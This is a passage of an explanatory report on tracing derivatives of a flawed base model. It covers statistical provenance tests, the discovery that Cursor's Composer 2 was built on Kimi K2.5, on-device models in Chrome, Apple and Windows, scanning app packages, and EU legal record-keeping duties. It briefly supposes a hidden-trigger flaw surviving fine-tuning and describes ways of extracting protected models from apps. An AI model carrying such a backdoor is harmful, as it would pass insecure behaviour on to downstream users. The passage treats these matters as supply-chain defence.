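Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so μ means little by itself. The investigator therefore also calculates μ for several control models, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of the model at the endpoint. The investigator identifies the suspected model as a parent only if its agreement is significantly higher than that of every control.

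In an invented example, the investigator uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The model at the endpoint agrees with the suspected parent on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 410. A standard two-proportion test gives a z-score of about 9.4, far beyond what chance would produce. If the suspected parent had agreed on only 430 prompts, the z-score would be about 0.9. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time, well above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the investigator would not report a parent.

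Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the test sets stricter limits for smaller probabilities. The smallest of the ten must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported parents were correct in the more varied of the two collections.

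*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a later, more successful trial of the same method, which found 146 of 160 true relationships among 176 models and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At those rates, testing 10,000 endpoints, 50 of which ran derivatives of the flawed model, would produce about 46 correct matches and four false ones. However, the false-match rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error, and false matches are more likely between unrelated models that resemble each other. Researchers deliberately included Qwen-based models with similar designs and training but different origins in a newer test, *Stemma* (2026).

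### Testing a pool of possible ancestors

The investigator may not have a particular parent in mind, and a model may have several ancestors. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between one target model and each candidate in a pool, for example as the share of prompts on which the two models give different next tokens.

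To check whether the closest candidate is unusually close, they then shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data produce a result at least as extreme. If that happens in no more than 5 per cent of the shuffles, they move the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the check on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate passes.

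At this 5 per cent setting, the list should contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95 per cent of the time. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models in length. The list cannot include an ancestor that is not in the pool.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the trials suggest. It holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity, and Qiu and colleagues used about 100,000. They also assume in the proof that all true ancestors are equally close to the target, but they found that a grandparent is usually further away than a parent, so the evidence that the method finds grandparents is experimental.

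Commercial endpoints are harder to test than the models in either study. The largest models had roughly 4 billion weights in Nikolić and colleagues' study and 3 billion in Qiu and colleagues', compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek R1. Both groups could also run the models themselves and take the single most likely token each time, whereas a provider may add hidden instructions, randomise the answers or limit the number of requests. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the derivative's maker is not trying to disguise it.

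Chen tried a clue that is easier to collect, the number of tokens that an endpoint reports for each prompt. Models that split text in the same way should give matching counts, apart from a fixed difference. The method correctly sorted all 12 pairs of endpoints that Chen used to calibrate it. Chen then tried 12 new pairs but could not measure six of them because of request limits, account restrictions or missing counts. Four of the remaining six pairs came from the same model family, and the method recognised only two of those four.

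A match from a black-box test is a reason to investigate further. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's owner might first compare its behaviour with another model's and, if the result is suspicious, seek access to the other model's weights through legal channels.

### Finding endpoints to test

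All these tests require a known endpoint. They can support or reject a suspected parent for that endpoint, but they cannot find other endpoints. The method from Qiu and colleagues lists likely ancestors of a known model, whereas someone tracing a flaw needs to find unknown descendants of a known ancestor.

The reseller audit shows how much work it can take to find endpoints. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 conference papers that had public code. They identified 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 of these called a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses and collected new addresses from the projects they found, repeating this until they found no new ones. This worked because researchers had published their code. An insurer that pays a provider to run its private fine-tune has no reason to publish the address, and an outsider who found it would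 normally need a key to send a request.

The provider has a list of the custom models on its machines. It could test each one against the flawed base model and warn the affected customers. This testing would miss any customer who had since moved to another provider.

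## Commercial products that do not name their base model

Some customers of inference providers sell products built on their fine-tunes under their own brands. Users may have no way of knowing which model the company started from. The best-documented example is Cursor, a programming tool. Its maker trained its own coding model from a Chinese open-weight model and did not mention the base model at launch.

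### How Kimi's name came out

Cursor launched the Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement over earlier versions to its first run of continued pretraining (further broad training of an existing model), but did not name the base model.

A developer who posts on X as Fynn identified the base model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays an application's internet traffic and can show its contents. One request contained the model's identifier, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, and "kimi-k2p5" is an obvious abbreviation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" are consistent with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

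The identifier alone did not prove the connection. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a customer asked Cursor to confirm or deny the report. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed it the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

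Cursor also quickly blocked the kind of interception that Fynn had used. It had already done so for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and Fynn thought that failing to do so for Composer 2 was probably an oversight.

### A dispute over permission

Moonshot's staff seem to have looked into the model too, and The Decoder credits them, rather than Fynn, with the discovery. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* describes a check of Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A company that continues training a model normally keeps its tokenizer, because the weights depend on it. But a matching tokenizer does not prove that one model was built from another, since a developer can copy a tokenizer and train a new model from scratch.

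According to VibecodedThis, someone at Moonshot named Du publicly accused Cursor and then deleted the post. Robinson responded to the criticism by saying that Cursor was following Kimi's licence, which requires large commercial products to display Kimi's name. On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), which said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the inference provider Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

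This suggests two explanations for the reversal. Du's team may not have known about the arrangement, or the companies may have agreed it only after the complaint. Vibecoded is a weak source, and the public statements do not settle the question. A Fireworks engineer had spent several months helping Cursor train the model, so those two companies were working together before the launch, but that does not show when Moonshot approved the arrangement. The date of approval matters for tracing a flaw, because it would show whether Moonshot knew about one of the most widely used derivatives of its model.

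### A quarter of the compute

Robinson also played down Kimi's contribution to Composer 2. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into Moonshot's base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

Composer 2 could still have more than a quarter of Kimi K2.5's flaws, because Cursor's engineers started with all of Kimi's weights, about 1.04 trillion, and adjusted them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models. On CursorBench, the company's own test, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. On the public test SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 had scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it and 73.0 by Moonshot's own measurement, so the improvement was either moderate or negligible. The extra training clearly changed some behaviour much more than other behaviour. Neither test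 could show whether a flaw such as a hidden trigger would have survived it.

### What Cursor disclosed afterwards

Cursor published the technical report within weeks of the launch. It named Kimi K2.5 as the base and said the company chose it after comparing candidate models' coding knowledge and speed. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush also thanked the teams behind Kimi and Fireworks.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and named its base model at launch, as Sanger had promised. *Introducing Composer 2.5* identifies the base as the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint that Composer 2 started from. Because the two models share a base, a flaw that Cursor's training removed from one could remain in the other. Composer 2 also remained available, so a warning about Kimi would have applied to both.

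*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the data used to further train Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as before and did not say which model generated them. If that model had a flaw, the tasks might have passed some of it on to Composer 2.5, and nobody could trace it from Composer 2.5's declared parent.

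SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's owner, on 14 August, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). It renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Grok is also the name of SpaceX's own family of models, so a new customer could easily assume that every model in Grok Build belongs to that family. In early December, Cursor's *Composer*, a product page with a banner announcing the new name, still listed Kimi K2.5 as the base and put Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent.

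### From Moonshot to the user

Composer 2 reached its users through this chain:

Moonshot AI → Fireworks AI → Cursor → Cursor's users

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and released the weights. Cursor trained the model further on its own cluster and uploaded the changes to the weights to shared storage after every step of reinforcement learning. Fireworks downloaded these changes and ran the updated model on practice tasks. Fireworks therefore held both the updated weights and a customer account in Cursor's name.

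Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company updated the live model every few hours, using signs of users' satisfaction. As with `deepseek-chat`, one name therefore covered a series of slightly different models.

Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers in March, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by The Decoder. Not all of them used Composer, since Cursor also offers models from other developers. Even so, a list of Kimi's derivatives that omitted Composer 2 would have left out a model with possibly several hundred thousand users. Customers can now also build their own agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) on Composer 2.5, so the chain of derivation can extend further.

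### If Kimi K2.5 had been flawed

The dispute was about credit and licensing, and nobody had reported a flaw in Kimi K2.5. But we can work out what would have happened to a warning if Moonshot had learned on launch day that Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote code with a security hole.

| Party | Knew that Composer 2 existed | Knew that it came from Kimi | Could reach Cursor | Could correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
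| Moonshot | Yes | Unclear before the discovery, yes after | Yes | No |
| Fireworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could probably stop running it |
| Cursor | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Users | Yes | No before, yes after | Yes | No, but could choose another model |

Fynn's discovery changed only the third column. Everybody already knew that Composer 2 existed and who sold it.

The discovery also did not help Fireworks and Cursor correct the model, and they were the only parties able to do so. If Moonshot had published a warning before the discovery, engineers at both companies would have recognised that it applied to Composer 2. Moonshot could also have asked Fireworks in writing to alert its customers. Cursor could then have withdrawn the model, or released a repaired version in one of its frequent updates, without publicly naming Kimi.

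But the users would have depended entirely on Cursor. Correcting the model would not have removed the insecure code it had already written, which would by then have been in customers' programs, so customers would have needed a warning to check it. Cursor would have had a commercial reason to keep that warning vague, because a detailed one could have revealed the base model. Once the base model was known, a customer who read about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 could have begun checking without waiting for Cursor.

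### Other products

Cursor probably built its earlier models on other developers' base models too. VibecodedThis reports that the first Composer, released in 2025, was also a fine-tuned open model, citing what users noticed about its tokens. Cursor's own statements are better evidence. Cassano said that Cursor made the first Composer with reinforcement learning alone and added continued pretraining for Composer 2. Robinson wrote in March 2026 that Cursor would do full pretraining in the future. Since Cursor had not yet pretrained a large model of its own, it almost certainly started the first Composer from another developer's. Cursor's report on Composer 2 compares the new model with Composer 1 and 1.5 but does not name a base for either.

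Other companies have volunteered which model they use. According to Fortune (2026), DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, wrote in July that the food-delivery company gives some of its lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Customers would see no sign of the model when ordering, and Fang's remark does not show whether DoorDash modified it or which of its services depend on it.

Fortune also reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. This matters to anyone tracing a flaw that can spread through training data, although it does not by itself make Inkling a derivative of Kimi.

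Even a detailed public account can be misleading about the base model. In the published transcript of the Cursor podcast, Cassano names Kimi as the starting point for Composer 2, but the host and the Fireworks engineer later appear to call the same model Qwen. This is probably a transcription error. Cursor used a small Qwen model, but only for a side experiment on its training method. An automated search of the transcript could easily misidentify Composer 2 as a Qwen derivative.

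### Why the known cases cannot be scaled up

Fynn's discovery depended on Cursor leaving its traffic readable, the model ID containing the base model's name, and a user with the right skills happening to look. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. If Cursor had done so, the proxy would have shown nothing useful, and outsiders would have had little reason to run a provenance test against Kimi.

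We cannot estimate how many commercial products leave their base model unnamed from the number of known cases, because the cases do not reveal what share of such products outsiders discover. Five known cases would be expected from ten such products if outsiders discovered half of them, or from 500 if they discovered one in a hundred.

The chance of discovery also varies between products. Cursor's customers are programmers, who know how to inspect a program's traffic and enjoy doing it. Most of an insurer's customers don't, and its chatbot may send every request through the insurer's own server, in which case the model's name never reaches the customer's computer. Coding tools are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, so these cases are not good evidence that the practice is mainly limited to coding companies or rare elsewhere.

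### Reasons for silence

Cursor said it had made a mistake, but journalists suspected a commercial motive. VentureBeat pointed out that investors valued the company at $29.3 billion partly as an AI research laboratory, and that some business and government customers are wary of Chinese technology. The Decoder thought Cursor was reluctant to admit that it could not build a leading model from scratch, as its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic do. These are reasonable guesses about Cursor's incentives, but not evidence of what anyone there intended. The company named Kimi prominently two months later, when its use of the model was already public.

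A company may also have promised its supplier confidentiality, for example in a hosting contract that forbids it to reveal which provider it uses or on what terms. This seems unlikely to explain Cursor's silence, since Moonshot publicly named Fireworks the day after the launch. Withholding the name may also provide some security, because anyone who knows that a product uses an open-weight base can download that base and look for weaknesses. But the company has to keep the name secret for as long as it sells the product, and Cursor did so for only a few hours.

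A company could meet some of these concerns by disclosing the base model only to customers. Business customers could ask for their contracts to name the model and require notice if it changes. They could then check for themselves whether a public warning about a model applies to the product. But the name would be hard to keep confidential among 50,000 businesses, and individual subscribers probably would not be told.

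Disclosing the name only to a regulator would keep it from competitors more reliably. The regulator could check that the company had acted on a warning, which users could not have done before Fynn's discovery. It would still have to make sure users heard about any flawed output they had already relied on, and it would have to keep its list current. Composer 2.5 replaced Composer 2 as the default after about two months, and Cursor and SpaceX are training a larger model from scratch, which would have a different parent or none.

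## Models shipped inside apps and devices

Cursor could update Composer every few hours because the model ran on servers. An app that has to work offline needs the weights on the user's phone or computer, so a corrected model has to reach every device. Outsiders can often extract and examine weights stored on a device, which they could not do with Composer's.

Google, Apple and Microsoft supply models with a browser or operating system, and many apps share them. An app maker can also pack a model into its own app. A manufacturer can put one in firmware, the built-in software that runs a device such as a doorbell camera.

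### One model shared by many apps

Google's Gemini Nano is a small language model that websites can use through the Chrome browser. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads the model when a page first calls a feature that needs it. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and chooses a larger or smaller variant (for example, 4 billion or 2 billion weights), so two people with "Gemini Nano" may have different models.

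Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time it starts. If it finds one, it downloads the whole model in the background and then switches to it. Google told Android Authority that users can turn the model off in Chrome's settings, after which it no longer downloads or updates. Employers can remove it through a company policy. Turning the model off or removing it would be a quick but crude way to respond to a flaw.

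An internal Chrome page shows users which model version they have, but a website cannot check this for its visitors. In a 2025 exchange with Ellis in a Chrome developer group, Steiner explained that Chrome deliberately hides the version from scripts. A website's operator could therefore read a warning about one version without knowing which visitors had it.

Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, wrote that the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, is built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and would reach devices later that year. A flaw in Gemma 4 would expose Gemini Nano 4, which would be one entry in a list of derivatives but could be on a very large number of phones.

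Apple changes its on-device model through operating system updates. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* tells app makers to retest their prompts because the model changes when a user installs version 26.4 or 27. Users who delay the update keep the old model.

Apple's 2026 models are also connected to Google's Gemini, but apparently through distillation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) quotes an Apple vice-president, Amar Subramanya, who called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". On that description they are not derivatives, though they could still have learned unwanted behaviour from Gemini's answers.

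Microsoft's equivalent, Phi Silica, arrives through Windows Update. Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) describes an August release for PCs with Intel processors. It installs automatically, but only on two versions of Windows 11 with the latest cumulative update. The owner can find the version number in the PC's update history, and Microsoft publishes a dated list of releases, so an investigator could work out when a particular PC got a particular model. The August notice does not explain what Microsoft changed, so readers can't tell from it whether the update fixed a flaw.

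### When a new model breaks the adapters

Replacing a shared model can break what app makers have built on it. Apple let app makers train adapters for the model in version 26 of its operating systems. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. App makers keep the finished adapters, each about 160 MB, on a server, and each user's device downloads the one that fits its system model.

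An adapter adjusts one set of base weights, so it no longer fits once Apple replaces them. If Apple corrects a flaw in the system model, every app maker with an adapter could have to train, test and upload a new one.

Apple at least had a record of which developers to warn, because they needed its permission to release an app with an adapter. But when a developer with adapters in several apps asked for a version of the toolkit for OS 27, in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple replied that it no longer supported adapters as of that release. Another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, directs developers to Core AI, a newer framework. Some developers may instead put a fine-tuned open-weight model in their apps, and Apple's list of adapter developers would not cover those derivatives.

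In Chrome, Google supplies the adapters for its own features, such as proofreading. Every new base model still needs new adapter weights, but Google can prepare both and Chrome downloads them, so websites that use the proofreader do not have to retrain anything.

### Models in a single app or in firmware

Suppose a travel app contains a fine-tuned open-weight model. If the base model's developer publishes corrected weights, the app maker has to repeat the fine-tuning, compress the result and release a new version of the app. The user's phone then has to install it. If the app downloads its weights separately, the app maker can deliver the new ones without an app store release, but still has to repeat the fine-tuning and compression.

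A correction to a firmware model may take more steps to reach devices. For example, the maker of a doorbell camera might have bought the model from a chip supplier that had adapted a public one. The supplier would have to pass on the correction, and the camera maker would have to test a new firmware version on each type of camera. Some cheap devices cannot accept updates.

The smallest devices are unlikely to contain large language models. *SoK*, a review of security research on phone models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), notes that microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside many appliances, have severe limits on memory and power. A flaw in a small public image or sound model is a more realistic concern for these devices.

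| Where the model is | Who can list installations | Who can replace the weights | If the device is offline | If support has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or operating system | Its supplier, at least for devices that report to it | Its supplier | Old model stays until the device reconnects | Last supplied model stays, unless the user can remove it |
| One app | App maker and store can count copies of the app | App maker | Old model stays until the app updates | Old model stays until the user deletes the app |
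| Firmware | Manufacturer, for devices that connect to it | Manufacturer, if the device accepts updates | Old model stays | Old model usually stays as long as the device is in use |

The second column concerns products. An app store that knows who installed an app may not know which model the app contains. The base model's developer usually knows neither, unless the app maker shares the information or the product's component list names the model.

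### Searching app packages

Researchers can look for models in published apps without asking the app makers. An Android app is a compressed package, much like a zip file, that contains program code, images and sometimes model files. In *Smart at what cost?*, Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) downloaded 16,653 popular free apps from Google Play and searched them for 69 known model formats. They checked candidate files for internal markers, such as "TFL3" in files made for Google's TensorFlow Lite software. They also searched the program code for inference libraries, which run models.

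They found such libraries in 377 apps and extracted working models from 342 of them. By comparing checksums, a kind of digital fingerprint, they found that only 318 of the 1,666 models in the apps were unique. Most of the rest were copies of ready-made models, so one flaw could have affected many apps even if no one had fine-tuned the models.

A layer-by-layer comparison also revealed some models that app makers had probably fine-tuned. Excluding duplicates, 9.02 per cent of the models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model. In 4.2 per cent of cases, the models differed in only three layers or fewer.

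Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, looked for the public parents. They compared models from apps with TensorFlow Hub, a Google collection that then offered 91 pre-trained models of this type, using two measures:

structural similarity = 2 × (layers that match in the same order) ÷ (total layers in both models)

parametric similarity = (longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights) ÷ (layers compared)

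For example, if a 66-layer model and a 68-layer model have 64 matching layers, their structural similarity is 128 ÷ 134, or about 0.96. The researchers compared weights only when this score was at least 0.8.

The researchers extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 101 apps. Of these, 182 were identical and came directly from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Among the remaining 85 models, 43 (50.59 per cent) were more than 80 per cent similar in structure to a public model. The paper's introduction gives the share as 61.18 per cent, but the paper's breakdown by task adds up to 43 models.

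Even the lower figure may overstate the number of derivatives, because anyone can train a model from scratch using a public design. Six of the 43 also had more than 95 per cent parametric similarity to the public model, which is much stronger evidence that they came from its weights.

### What the app-store counts cover

The first large study of this kind, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), examined 16,500 popular Android apps. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extracted 1,883 models from 334 iPhone apps.

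| Study | Apps examined | Apps with on-device AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, September 2018 | 16,500 | 211, as Almeida and colleagues report it | 1.3% |
| Almeida and colleagues, April 2021 | 16,653 | 342 with extractable models | 2.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, published 2021 | 62,822 | 101 with TensorFlow Lite models | 0.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, September 2022 | 2,907 | 334 with working models | 11.5% |

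These shares do not form a trend because the studies used different methods. Huang, Hu and Chen looked for only one format, while Hu and colleagues deliberately added apps that were likely to contain models. In the latter study's ordinary sample of top free iPhone apps, the share was 190 of 2,312, or 8.2 per cent. Almeida and colleagues offer a better comparison for growth because they repeated their search after about a year and found that the number of models had doubled from 821.

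*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a larger study analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. None of these totals is a good guide to language models in apps today. Almeida and colleagues classified 1,531 of their models by task, and only 17 worked with language.

Recent studies have looked for language models more directly. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) describes 149 Android apps that use them, but the apps came from GitHub and many were small projects. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to interpret component names in 4,201 Android apps and found more than three times as many AI apps as an older keyword method. It sampled only apps already identified as using AI or whose descriptions suggested it, and its count included apps that send requests to cloud services. Neither sample can show what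 share of apps in the stores has a language model on the phone, or how many of those models come from a given base model.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes a Wordle-style puzzle game for Android whose developer tried small Gemma and Qwen models. Outsiders can trace the developer's choices through the project's public history, which contains 204 recorded changes over five days, about 90 of them related to AI. Few commercial app makers publish anything similar.

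File sizes have also changed. The models that Hu and colleagues found averaged 0.45 MB, while *Menta* (2025) describes a fine-tuned mental health model for iPhones that takes up 2.33 GB, about 5,000 times as much. App makers have a much stronger reason to have the app download a file that large after installation, so searching the original package is less useful than it was in 2021.

### What a search can miss

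Encryption hides a model file's contents but often leaves the inference library visible. Almeida and colleagues found 35 apps with such libraries but no readable model, and encryption explains some of these cases. Their method could show that these apps probably used AI, but not which model they contained.

An encrypted model can sometimes be extracted, because the app has to decrypt it before running it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41 per cent of machine-learning apps had no model protection, and investigators could extract models from 66 per cent of the protected ones. Models in about 80 per cent of the apps therefore appear to have been accessible.

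The remaining 20 per cent may differ from the rest, because companies have more reason to protect a model they paid to customise than a free one they copied. In the study of 200,000 apps, searching packages worked for 48.81 per cent of all models but only 33.83 per cent of unique ones. More advanced methods, such as reading a model from the phone's memory, often failed on real apps.

If an app downloads its model after installation, its package may lack even indirect clues to the model. Liu and colleagues found apps that advertised AI but had no AI components in their packages, possibly because the apps downloaded them later. An investigator can install such an app and capture the download, but this takes longer than scanning a package and may require an account or subscription.

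Unusual formats can make a model harder to find or read. Hu and colleagues could see the structure of models in Apple's Core ML format but not their trained weights. Some developers compile the model into program code, which leaves no separate model file to find. NeuroDeX is a tool for reconstructing models from such code. Ordinary format conversion is less of an obstacle once both files are readable. Among 332 matches between iPhone and Android, Hu and colleagues found 62 with the same structure and weights in different formats. Comparing file checksums would have missed these 62.

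### A renamed copy of Qwen2

In this invented example, the maker of the travel app fine-tunes a small Qwen2 model on tourists' questions. It compresses the result with Q4_K_M, converts it to GGUF and saves it in the app as `phrases.dat`. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes nearly the same steps for a real phone app with a Qwen2 model, apart from the new name. An investigator who unpacks the travel app would find these clues:

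| Clue | Does it survive? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Original file name | No | Nothing |
| Checksum of the original file | No | Nothing |
| Inference library in the app | Yes | The app can run a language model |
| Format marker inside the file | Yes | `phrases.dat` is a GGUF model |
| Architecture, number of layers and their sizes | Yes, because the library needs them | The model has a Qwen2 design of a certain size |
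| Exact original weights | No | Nothing |
| Approximate pattern of the weights | Probably | Which Qwen2 model is the likely parent |
| Copyright notice | Probably not | The parent, if the notice is still there |

Huang, Hu and Chen's test for identical weights would fail here because compression rounds almost every number. Suppose one weight was 0.1234 in Qwen2 and 0.1251 after fine-tuning, and compression rounds to the nearest 0.02. The app then contains 0.12, which differs from the public value but matches it if the investigator compresses the public model in the same way. Across millions of weights, the app's model should match its true parent much more closely than it matches an unrelated model of the same design.

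The missing copyright notice would not be unusual. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the application had kept the model's notice in only 121 (5.75 per cent) of 2,104 audited links between models and the applications that used them.

An investigator who has the file can also run it and test for the flaw directly. If the app maker had encrypted the file and the investigator could not open it, the only clues left might be the library and the file size. Size is a poor guide to origin because different models can be nearly the same size. In the Menta project, Menta took up 2.33 GB, and the compressed versions of Phi-4 Mini and Qwen-3 took up 2.40 GB and 2.30 GB.

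To find every app with a derivative of Qwen2, its developer would have to search whole app stores. Liu and colleagues counted about 2.3 million actively maintained apps on Google Play alone. A scan could quickly exclude most apps without a relevant library or file, but it would also miss some that download their models later.

Once a scan identifies an app, its developer should be fairly easy to contact, because app stores publish developers' details. But there may be almost as many developers as apps. The 334 iPhone apps in the study by Hu and colleagues came from 297 developers, and each would have to release its own correction.

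## Laws, licences and component lists that oblige someone to keep a record

If every app maker had to declare its base model, nobody would need to scan millions of apps for descendants of Qwen2. Several laws, licences and technical standards come close to requiring such a declaration. But most of them make a supplier describe its model to the businesses that use it, and somebody tracing a flaw needs a list of those businesses.

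| Instrument | Who records what | Who receives it | Does it show which products contain a given base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer describes its model | EU regulator on request, and companies that build on the model | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Maker documents its system and signs an agreement with the model's supplier | Authorities and the supplier | Possibly, for high-risk systems only |
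| EU Cyber Resilience Act, component list (from December 2027) | Manufacturer lists a product's components | Authorities on request | Only if the list goes back to the base model |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reports (since September 2026) | Manufacturer reports exploited flaws and severe incidents | EU and national cybersecurity bodies | Only products with a reported problem |
| AI bill of materials | Supplier lists models, datasets and software | Anyone the supplier chooses | Yes, if the supplier enters the parent |
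| Kimi K2.5 and Llama licences | Company displays the model's name | The public | Sometimes |
| MIT and Apache licences | Company keeps a notice in copies it distributes | People who receive a copy | Rarely |

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A small image classifier in a doorbell camera would not qualify. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

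The developer has to keep a technical file and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. DATUREX's *Annex XI* lists the file's contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and methods of distribution. The AI Office could learn from the methods of distribution that a model is available on Hugging Face and in Bedrock, but not who obtained it there.

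The developer must also give a separate document to companies that build the model into their own systems, covering the model's uses, technical requirements and training data. The Commission's summary of these duties includes no obligation on those companies to tell the developer what they built.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office could send Moonshot a similar request about Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot's file would not mention an insurer's private fine-tune.

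Open-source developers may be exempt from both documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that allows use, modification and distribution without monetisation. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption makes little difference to tracing derivatives, because the two documents would not have listed them anyway.

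### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a "provider" with documentation duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Most fine-tunes fall far below this threshold, as an invented example shows. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include a way to estimate computation from a model's architecture, for which developers commonly use this formula:

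training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold is then 2.4 × 10^23. An insurer that fine-tunes all the weights on 50 million tokens of old claims uses 2.4 × 10^18 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the insurer would need 5 trillion tokens. The guidelines include simpler thresholds for companies that cannot know or estimate how many operations the original training used, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

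Cursor is probably an exception, because its figures for Composer 2 imply that it used about three times as much computation as Moonshot used on the base model, or nine times the threshold. But even a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and new training data. Cursor would find it hard to describe its changes without identifying the base model, but the description would go to the AI Office and to companies building on Composer, not to Moonshot or ordinary users.

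### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, must keep technical documentation on how the system works and what it was built from. These duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

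One of these duties could give a base model's developer the names of some of its users. The European Union requires the maker of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the supplier of its model, and it kept this requirement in amendments that took effect in July 2026. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the AI Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption explicitly excludes general-purpose models. The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

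Read literally, the rule would require Alibaba to sign an agreement with every maker of a high-risk system that uses Qwen, including makers that downloaded the weights without contacting anyone. Alibaba would then have a list of those makers. But the article does not explain how a model developer could reach an agreement with a company it has never heard of. If regulators accepted standard terms attached to the download, Alibaba would still not have the makers' names. A maker that gets Qwen through a cloud service might sign with the cloud company instead.

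### Component lists under the Cyber Resilience Act

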